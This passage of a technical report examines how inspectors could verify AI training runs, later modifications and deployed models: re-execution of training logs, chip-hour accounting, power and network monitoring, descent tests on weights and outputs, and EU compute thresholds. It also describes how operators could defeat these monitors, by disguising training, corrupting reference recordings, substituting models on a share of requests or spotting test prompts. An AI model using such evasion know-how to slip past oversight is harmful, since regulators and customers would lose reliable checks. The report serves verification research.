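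Rare falsehoods are again easy to miss. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding low-compute tests that the verifier can apply to every segment. One candidate is Choi and colleagues' memorisation test, which checks whether a model predicts its most recent training data unusually well.

Re-execution comes from an earlier idea called proof of learning. Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a developer to be able to show that it had done the work of training a model, for example to settle a dispute over who owned it. The developer keeps a log much like Shavit's transcript. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log. If Wᵢ is the model at one checkpoint, xᵢ is the data that follows and g is the declared training procedure, then every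 step must satisfy

distance between Wᵢ₊₁ and g(Wᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ ε.

Repeating the step must give a result within ε of the recorded one, where ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept. According to *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), reproducing a computation shows that the claim is plausible. It establishes only that the declared steps could have produced these weights.

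Jia and colleagues argued that reversing the training process to invent a log would take at least as much work as training. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports that later researchers found ways to make false proofs with little work.

### Why honest repeats differ

The tolerance ε is necessary because two honest repeats of the same training step can give slightly different weights. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. For a machine that keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 and then adding another 0.4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001. AI chips divide long sums among many small units and don't always combine the parts in the same order. Different models of chip may also do the arithmetic differently.

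Even small differences like these mean a verifier can't simply compare fingerprints. A developer can remove some of the variation with software that fixes the order of operations, though this may slow training. The verifier can also use the same type of chip as the developer. Otherwise, it can measure how much honest repeats differ and set the tolerance just above that. Baker and colleagues note that in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, random hardware differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. Checking one segment at a time also helps, because each repeat starts from a recorded checkpoint, so small differences can't build up over the whole run.

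A generous tolerance makes false alarms less likely but deception easier. Baker and colleagues suggest further conditions that would make a false transcript harder to construct. Besides the committed starting point and data order that Choi and colleagues use, the verifier could check that the weights never change abruptly between checkpoints and that the model improves at about the rate expected from past training runs. Nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient. These conditions are based on how training normally goes, so a new kind of forgery might satisfy them all.

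Re-execution also requires computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" that each side secures in its own way. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the surrounding room and every connection out of it, so that little more than a pass or fail result can leave. Nuclear inspectors have long worked under similar supervision, escorted by the country they are inspecting.

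### Accounting for the chips' time

Suppose re-execution confirms the declared run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the verifier can compare that figure with what they could have done. Shavit uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as the peak speed of an H100. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so useful work might reach 40 per cent of the peak. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 such chips could do

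10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The declared run leaves about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, which is enough for another run of 10²⁵ FLOP. There may be an innocent explanation, such as repairs, failed experiments or a chatbot service that used the same chips. Under this method, called compute accounting, the developer would have to declare those too, and the verifier would check a sample of them. Scher and Thiergart describe the result as a register of what every chip did, which a data centre's operator can use to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

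The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of 40 per cent utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. Suppose the developer declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which appears to account for all the available time at 40 per cent. If its engineers had reached 50 per cent, the chips could have done another 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the hospital's base model required. A cautious verifier could assume 50 per cent, but would then suspect an honest developer who only managed 40.

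Electricity gives a separate estimate, because every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power that a chip draws as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power used for everything else. A meter shows only P. Suppose it reads 600 watts and 100 of them are overhead. The other 500 watts could mean 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at one trillionth of a joule each, or twice as many at half the energy. The energy per operation depends on the kind of numbers involved, where they are stored and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these.

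Kimpson and colleagues then calculated the most hidden work that a perfect power meter couldn't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. Using measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips, they obtained 1.16 in the worst case. The fraction can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in others. That figure is a theoretical limit, but a schedule designed to deceive hid at least 0.41. A power meter alone is therefore weak evidence of how much computing took place.

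The limit falls to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, which include letting the verifier re-execute the declared work and measure how much energy it should take. If that fraction applied to the 10,000 chips, whose full-speed capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could still hide about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three quarters of the compute for the hospital's base model but far too little for a second run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Re-execution and power measurement are much more useful together than alone.

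### Tapping the network

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers so that a verifier can compare it with what the declared work should have sent. In principle, it provides more detail than a power meter. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and those between individual chips around a terabyte a second, so even the slower link would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. A verifier would have to either store only a sample or analyse the data as it passed.

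Baker and colleagues think that taps between individual chips would give the best evidence, but those links use proprietary technology that manufacturers would have to redesign. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss traffic between chips in the same server. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier also needs the keys. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from a cluster's traffic that it ran the declared program and nothing else.

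Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network instead of recording it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. An answer to a nurse's question is a few kilobytes of text and would pass easily over the slow links. But ordinary training across many such groups requires the chips to share adjustments to every weight, up to 140 gigabytes at a time for the hospital's base model. The limit would need regular review, since developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. However, inspectors would have to check only the cables and network equipment, and would not need access to any code.

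### Measuring one GPU

Compute accounting measures how much work the chips did. A sensor might also show whether that work was training or inference, because the two draw current in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that earlier researchers trained software to recognise training from electrical or on-chip measurements, with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions. The software performed much worse against some disguises that were not in the examples it was trained on.

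Kimpson took the opposite approach, fitting a model only to permitted work and treating anything unfamiliar as suspicious. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. He divided the recordings into five-second windows, described each by 25 features of its electrical pattern, and fitted the model to windows of declared work from several days.

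The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. On the test day he hid 188 complete episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor found all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

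That false alarm rate is less certain than it sounds, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. All the hidden episodes used the same disguise, so this test did not cover the other four disguises.

The method depends heavily on the reference, the set of recordings that shows what permitted work looks like. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would notice at once. A corrupt reference is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while the verifier records the reference, the monitor can miss later training and raise no alarm on declared work, so the verifier sees the same results as from a monitor that works well.

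Kimpson likens the problem to nuclear warhead inspection, where inspectors who compare a warhead with a reference object must first know that the reference is real. He recommends that the verifier supervise the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions. In an exploratory check, a short reference from a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time to see whether the monitor reacts. These test runs should closely resemble permitted work, because a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training.

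An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Those alarms would be correct under a treaty that requires operators to declare everything, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the cause was a forbidden training run or other work, such as a physics simulation.

### From one GPU to a data centre

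Kimpson's test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the hospital's base model. A commercial data centre serves several models to customers whose demand changes by the hour, and the reference would have to include each kind of declared work. Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow, whether one probe could cover several chips, or what would happen if the operator adjusted its disguises to defeat the monitor, as a hostile state would certainly try to do.

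False alarms also increase with the number of chips. One alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time is tolerable for one chip, but 10,000 idle chips with the same rate would produce about 1,200 alarms an hour. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so a verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at the same moment. This seems sensible but would need testing on a real cluster.

A simpler arrangement is to put one meter on the whole building's power supply. About once a second, a large training run pauses its heavy computing while the chips exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The rhythm drifts as parts slow down or overheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked the drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. With a meter that took at least two readings a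 second, they detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one was effective, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small training experiments, this method also required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, an operator would need roughly two to four times as many chips, or as much time, and would therefore be easier to catch through a chip count.

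All of these data-centre results come from simulated power readings. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research on electricity grids and built the model of inference themselves. The detector responds to any load with a rhythm similar to that of training, and it would miss a training run that didn't follow the usual cycle. A trial at a working data centre, with the operator's permission, would show fairly quickly whether the simulations are realistic.

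### Prototypes in 2026

In May 2026 the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that Amodo Design, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototype verification systems. Amodo had some equipment running by November, since it hosted the H200 and the sensor that Kimpson used. Amodo describes this service as GPU infrastructure for security research, which is some way from a device that two governments could install in each other's data centres.

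Workshop participants were more optimistic about proving which model is running than about proving how a developer trained it. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes evidence about training, including the amount of compute, as a direction for future research. Confidential computing, which protects a program from the machine's owner, is typically not yet practical for large-scale training or for the biggest models. Researchers presented early work on identifying a chip's workload from its power use. They also presented a prototype that makes repeated inference give matching results despite rounding differences, though matching results would be harder to achieve for a large training run.

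Participants also wanted methods that don't require operators to replace or modify their hardware. At the workshop, Baker outlined one in which the verifier would challenge a data centre to prove what its memory contains. In a related idea from Baker and colleagues' paper, the verifier sends the chips enough data to fill most of their memory and then asks for it back. If the chips return it correctly, they had little room for another model at that moment.

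Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one design for a secure processor, fitted beside existing AI chips to check what they do, could probably be ready in less than two years, but they thought the great majority of the methods they examined would need years of research. Eighteen months later, the organisations at the workshop were still recruiting people to build prototypes.

### A training run on the six tests

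Few organisations can assemble 10,000 AI chips, so a verifier of large runs would have only a short list of developers and cloud firms to deal with. It would depend on them for almost all its evidence, because the transcript, the chips and the power cables are on private property. An outsider with no right of entry can learn little about a run beyond what satellite images show and what the developer chooses to publish.

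A verifier who gains entry could make a large deception difficult. The developer would need a false transcript that passes re-execution, a plausible account of every chip-hour, and power readings that agree with both. Small deceptions would be much easier because each check has a margin of error. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend methods outside the chip for rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. These margins will matter more as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

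A training transcript contains nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret, so re-execution needs a trusted cluster. Power readings reveal less, which *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests could be an advantage in verification between states. Sensors can also raise an alarm during a run, when there may still be weeks left to stop it. Re-execution can begin once the developer has saved a few checkpoints, but a verifier who waits for the final transcript will start only after the model has been trained.

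A developer that has paid for a training run can afford to re-execute 1 to 3 per cent of it. Sensors are simple devices, but precise accounting might require millions of them, one for every chip. They would still cost less than new chips with better security. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost 120 billion dollars.

These methods are of no practical use to the hospital, which wants to know about the model it received and has no right to inspect the developer's data centre. A regulator could start with the simpler methods by requiring developers to keep training transcripts and records of chip use, checking these against the number of chips and the electricity bills, and rerunning a sample of the training on its own secure cluster. The threat of prosecution for false records would make up for some of the technical uncertainty.

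Two rival states could not rely on prosecution, and each would expect the other to assign its best engineers to defeat the checks. They would need sensors that both had examined, a trusted cluster, and inspectors present when the reference recordings were made. The tests on real hardware have so far involved only a few chips, so a sensible next step would be for a friendly operator to let some researchers try to hide a training run in a real data centre while others try to find it.

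## Can fine-tuning and other later changes be detected?

The hospital would learn little about its chatbot from a verified pretraining run, because the vendor changed the model afterwards. Most such changes use too little computing power for a chip count or power meter to reveal them. A verifier can instead compare the finished model with the model it supposedly came from. This works well when the finished model started from the original's weights, but less well when it was only trained on another model's answers.

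### What can happen after pretraining

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on example questions together with the answers it should give, such as nurses' questions and approved replies. An adapter achieves something similar more cheaply. The developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. In the common method called Low-Rank Adaptation, the software replaces a table of weights W with

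W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the two contain 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. A vendor can keep the adapter in a separate file, and the base model's fingerprint then stays the same even though the chatbot behaves differently. An inspector would have to ask for fingerprints of both files.

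In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Compression makes a model smaller by rounding its weights or removing parts of it. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

| Change | With open weights | Through a hosted service |
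|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, adapters | Anyone with a few suitable chips | Customers, if the provider offers it |
| Reinforcement learning | Anyone, but large runs need many chips | Customers, if the provider offers it |
| Merging, compression | Anyone, often on ordinary computers | Only the provider |
| Distillation | Anyone | Anyone who can collect enough of the model's answers |

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how hosted fine-tuning usually works. The customer cleans and uploads its data, and the provider runs the training on its own machines for a fee, typically based on the volume of data. The provider normally keeps the resulting weights, so it controls every change to the model except distillation, which happens on somebody else's computers.

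### Too small for compute monitoring

The vendor's fine-tuning, at 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is roughly 1/240,000 of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even the most precise compute accounting could leave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained on 10,000 chips, which is enough for more than 100,000 jobs of this size.

Other changes take even less computation. Averaging two 70-billion-parameter models requires about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, 300 million times fewer than the fine-tuning. For distillation, a teacher of the same size would use about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to write 100 million tokens of answers, at two operations per parameter for each token. The teacher would be running ordinary inference, so measuring its chips would not distinguish distillation from other uses.

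The exception is reinforcement learning at frontier developers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. This is self-reported, and the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning probably varies a good deal between developers. But if a developer followed a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same amount of reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning alone would occupy about 3,200 chips for three months, at the rate per chip assumed earlier. Compute accounting could catch a run of that size. It might be harder to classify with sensors, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, as it does in normal use.

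### What happens to a certificate

A certificate for a base model covers the weights that the examiners tested. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, so a regulator can't assume that the certificate also applies to a derivative.

Honest retraining causes a similar problem, for example when the vendor fine-tunes the chatbot again each month to include new guidelines. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that tests of one checkpoint do not describe the next version, so a developer should make claims about the failure rate of the whole training recipe. An auditor would then need to test several models made with that recipe. For the small recipes in the paper, a full audit took minutes to hours of computing, so access was a bigger obstacle than paying for chips.

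Under the EU AI Act, planned retraining of a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in the original assessment. The provider therefore does not have to restart the legal process every month, but the hospital still needs evidence that each new version works.

### Testing descent from outputs

One of the hospital's original questions was whether the vendor had used the base model it named. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* offers a way to check this without access to the vendor's weights. The method of Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually continues to make many of the same word choices as its parent:

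1. The tester chooses a suspected parent and a set of control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the model under test.
2. The tester writes a set of short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious next word.
3. Each model receives the same prompts, and the tester records the first token of each reply.
4. For the suspected parent and each control, the tester calculates the share of prompts on which it gives the same token as the model under test.
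5. The tester concludes that the model descends from the suspected parent only if the parent's share is significantly higher than every control's.

Suppose the chatbot agrees with the named base model on 55 per cent of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 45 per cent. If two models really had equal rates of about 50 per cent, the difference between their measured rates would typically be about

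√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022.

The observed difference of 0.10 is about 4.5 times as large, which would happen by chance only a few times in a million. Comparing the parent with many controls makes a lucky result more likely, so the tester requires stronger evidence. With ten controls and an overall error limit of 5 per cent, the strictest comparison must have a probability below 0.5 per cent, and this one is well below that.

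Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 Hugging Face models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). These figures are for searches in which the tester had no particular parent in mind. When the tester started with one suspected parent, as the hospital would, precision was close to 100 per cent.

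Using more prompts helped the test find weaker similarities between related models, but it also turned up similarities between models with no common history. The choice of controls mattered even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell below 10 per cent on the more varied of two collections. They warn that two independent medical models may often agree because they answer the same kinds of question, so the hospital should include other medical models among its controls.

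The hospital could run the test with about 500 prompts instead of 3,000 if the prompts were carefully selected. It would need direct access to the model, because the vendor's standing instructions and filters could alter the first word of a reply. It would also need a reasonably honest vendor, since Nikolić and colleagues assume that whoever modified the model was not trying to defeat the test. Extensive retraining can also hide a real parent model. Failing to find a parent is therefore weak evidence that a model is original.

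### Testing descent from weights

An inspector who has both sets of weights can use a much stronger test. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing units, and the position of each one depends on the random weights that training starts from. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally leaves them in place, so a child model inherits its parent's arrangement.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models began from separate random starts. For one layer, the tester pairs each unit in the first model with a unit in the second so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. Paired units should usually have the same position in the layer if one model descends from the other, and unrelated positions if the models are independent. With only five units, the chance of every position matching at random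 is 1 in 120, and with thousands it is negligible.

The tester measures how closely the positions agree with the formula

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. Identical orders give r = 1, and unrelated orders give a value near zero. The tester converts r into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were independent, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

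These p-values are exact under assumptions about training that usually hold, whatever data the developers used. Membership inference, by contrast, has an unknown false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that shared the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs, and their p-values from the main tests were smaller than the software could represent.

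Comparing weights also clearly revealed the relationship after heavy retraining. Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 itself. Simply comparing outputs was less reliable. The outputs of Code Llama, a programming model made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of some unrelated models did.

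The test can also check a company's account of where its model came from. Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked online in January 2024, and Mistral's chief executive then said the company had retrained it from Llama 2. In 2025 Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu-70B was related to Llama 2 70B, with a p-value again too small to represent. Llama 2's p-values with two other models of the same size were 0.571 and 0.539, as expected for independent models.

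A positive result doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third, so an investigator also needs release dates or training records. The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, and someone modifying a model can deliberately defeat the test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that works across architectures and withstood their attempts to disguise a model's origin. Its output is not an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. The test can also compare individual layers, and it matched the layers of the small model Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had derived them.

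### What remains after distillation

A student that starts from its own random weights does not inherit its teacher's arrangement of units. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of the teacher, even if it learned entirely from the teacher's answers. For example, a test of Vicuna's weights can identify Llama as a parent, but would not detect that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

Distillation can leave traces in how the student writes. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that training a student on its teacher's responses made it harder, but not impossible, to tell which of the two had written an answer. Showing that a student learned from a particular teacher is more difficult, because many chatbots learned from similar text.

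Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, test for distillation by training two groups of comparison models. One group learns from the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and the other only from reference answers. The auditor measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then checks which group the suspect resembles. At a significance level of 2 per cent, the test identified every distilled suspect. But the experiment used a single teacher with 7 billion parameters and students with 3 billion, and an auditor would need to train new comparison models for each case.

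Some models send each piece of text through a few specialised parts, called experts. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses the pattern of which experts are chosen as a signature. When the tester can see only a model's outputs, the method trains stand-in models to reproduce the pattern. It classified every case correctly, but that test involved only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and versions of one small student model.

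A developer can also watermark its model's answers in advance, much as a data owner can watermark a dataset. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that a student model trained on those answers retains a trace of the watermark in its weights. Further training on unwatermarked text can make the trace undetectable in the student's outputs, but a tester with access to the weights can still recover it. A low score on an outputs-only test therefore does not show that a model was not trained on the watermarked answers.

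These results come from small experiments published within about a year, and nobody has shown that the methods work on two frontier models trained on much of the same web data. Even a correct positive result may have an innocent explanation, because people post chatbot answers online and a developer can train on a rival's outputs without meaning to.

### The EU's one-third rule

Regulators also have to decide who is responsible for a modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July 2025, address this for the AI Act. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the possibility of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As an indication, the Commission uses compute:

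compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

For an original model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model has 70 billion parameters, a modifier would have to train it on nearly 8 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. The vendor's fine-tuning uses about 1/79,000 of that compute.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. The hospital's base model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the Commission has not classed it as a systemic risk, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a vendor that knows this figure and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, 63 times less, for one that can't work it out. The hospital's vendor would be far below even the lower threshold.

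A modifier who becomes a provider must document the change and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the new version's risks. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The FAQ adds that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

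The Commission reasons that a modification this large will probably change a model in ways its original provider could not foresee. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. The threshold is a reasonable way to find modifiers who have done enough work to have something to document, but it is much less convincing as a measure of danger.

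Llemma's additional training, over more than one round of fine-tuning, used more than a third as much compute as Llama 2's training. It made the model better at mathematics. But a fine-tuning job that removes safety training can fall far below that one-third threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research showing that thresholds for training compute can miss capabilities that developers gain by fine-tuning or reusing existing models. Under the Commission's counting rules, a developer who distils a model also need not count the compute used to train the teacher model.

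*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type. Standing instructions, document search and minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial. Substantial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards would count as substantial. This follows risk more closely than compute does, but a regulator would need to know what the modifier did and decide which fine-tuning is minor. Compute at least gives the regulator and the modifier a number to argue about, although the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

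The modifier still reports that number. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute, or to confirm that nobody has used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold. The Commission may revise its approach as modifications grow, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year. It would also be sensible to require tests of any modified model that its new owner intends for dangerous or sensitive work, regardless of compute.

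### What a hosted service can screen

If the vendor used a hosted fine-tuning service, the provider would be well placed to check the change, because it knows who the customer is, receives the training data before the job begins, and chooses which settings to allow. The provider could search the data for forbidden material and keep a signed record of the base model, the data's fingerprint and the number of tokens.

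Checking the data isn't enough, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody would predict from the examples. The provider should therefore also test the new model before the customer can use it, and compare the results with the base model's. Generating a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, only 1/600 of the compute for the fine-tuning. If the model passes, the provider can continue to monitor how people use it and withdraw it if necessary. Neither is possible once somebody has downloaded the weights.

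However, the provider would be checking a paying customer, and it earns money from both fine-tuning and later use of the model, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the provider ran the tests and acted on them. The hospital would also have to let another company see the records it uses for training, or remove the patients' details first.

The European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer legally counts as having modified a model through a hosted service. A provider that keeps the weights may therefore have both the means and a legal reason to screen carefully.

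### Later changes on the six tests

The number of parties a regulator would have to inspect depends almost entirely on whether the weights are open. A regulator could inspect the main hosted services, but Hugging Face alone lists nearly three million models, and people can modify a downloaded model without publishing the result. Outsiders can get good evidence of changes when both the original model and the modified version are public. For a closed model, they can usually test only its outputs.

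Tests of weights are hard for a careless or mildly dishonest modifier to fool, and the newer ones may work despite some deliberate attempts to disguise the changes. Tests for distillation are too new to support an accusation by themselves. Comparing outputs reveals few of the developer's secrets, but comparing weights reveals a great deal unless the developer runs the test in a secure place and releases only the result, as it might for re-execution.

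A hosted service can stop a harmful modification before anyone uses it. A test of whether one model was derived from another can be run only once the new model exists, so it is more useful for enforcing a licence or tracing a known fault than for preventing harm. The computing required is seldom a serious obstacle, because sending a few thousand short prompts or comparing two files takes far less than a training run.

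The practical course for the hospital is to require fingerprints of the base model and any adapter, run an outputs test to check that the model came from the named parent, and repeat its own safety tests after every update. A regulator could do the same if it had access to the weights, and it could require hosted services to keep records of their screening. A rival state can test the models the other side publishes, but it has no comparable way to find a secret derivative on a few chips in a government building. An agreement that depended on preventing secret fine-tuning would have to control access to the weights.

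## Can an outsider verify which model is being served?

The hospital tested its chatbot in March, and its nurses still rely on it in September. An inspector can confirm that the vendor's stored weights file has not changed, but the cloud firm's servers may be running something else, and the hospital sees only the text that comes back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways an operator could save money without telling its customers. It could send questions to a smaller model at busy times, round the weights more coarsely, ignore the earlier part of a long conversation, or return a stored answer to a similar question. A nurse is unlikely to notice any of these from one reply.

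Outside evaluators have the same difficulty, because their findings apply only to the model they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that proof of which version is running would let an auditor or user see whether earlier results still apply. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposes tying a published test score to particular weights, so that a customer can later challenge a service to show that it uses those weights.

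A change in a model's answers is hard to interpret from outside, as a well-known dispute from 2023 shows. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent in three months. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a model could appear to collapse on such a test just by changing its usual guess from "prime" to "composite". The figures above come from a later version that included composite numbers. On an even mix, giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent, so the fall may still reflect a change in the model's usual guess more than a loss of ability. Either way, a customer who had tested the March model was getting different answers by June.

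### Comparing outputs

The easiest check needs only ordinary access to the service. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so one model gives varied replies to the same prompt, and a tester has to compare many replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test that works roughly as follows:

1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a trusted copy of the model and several times to the service.
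2. The tester measures how similar the replies to each prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character.
3. From these similarities, the tester calculates the distance between the two sets of replies.
4. The tester shuffles replies between the sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something different.

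The squared distance is

D² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B),

where A is the set of replies from the trusted copy, B is the set from the service, and S is the average similarity between two replies. Suppose two replies from the same source have an average similarity of 0.40, and replies from different sources have 0.34. Then D² is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.68 = 0.12. If the service were running the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and D² would be close to zero.

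Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers' software sends prompts) that offered Meta's open Llama models. At 11 of them, the distribution of replies differed from the distribution that Meta's published weights produce. The test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be deliberate rounding, a software fault or an undisclosed setting. A different distribution is also not always worse.

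A provider can make the test much weaker by substituting another model on only some requests. If it substitutes on a share q of requests, the expected D² falls to q² times its full value. At 20 per cent, the 0.12 in the example becomes 0.0048, which is hard to distinguish from chance without very many replies. Song, citing an audit of model substitution, reports that such tests fail when the share is 20 per cent or less. A provider that recognises the test prompts could also answer those with the right model and use another for the rest.

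With a closed model, the customer has no trusted copy to compare against. The hospital could keep the replies from its March tests as a reference. That would show whether the chatbot had changed since March, but not whether the vendor had supplied the named model in the first place. Testing the outputs to identify the model's parent wouldn't show this either, because an older version or a coarsely rounded copy may have the same parent as the named model.

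### Repeating the computation

A checker who has the weights can check a reply by running the model again. This takes less time than generating the reply did, because the model had to produce tokens one at a time, while the checker can process all the tokens in the finished reply together. As in the re-execution of training, the checker has to allow for rounding differences.

TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, compares numbers from inside the model. While answering, the provider records the largest values in the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next token. Song puts the record at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. For a model with 4,096 two-byte values per token, storing all the values for 32 tokens would take 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much. The checker processes the same text and tests whether its own values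 are close enough to the recorded ones. Ong and colleagues reported no false alarms and no missed substitutions in their experiments.

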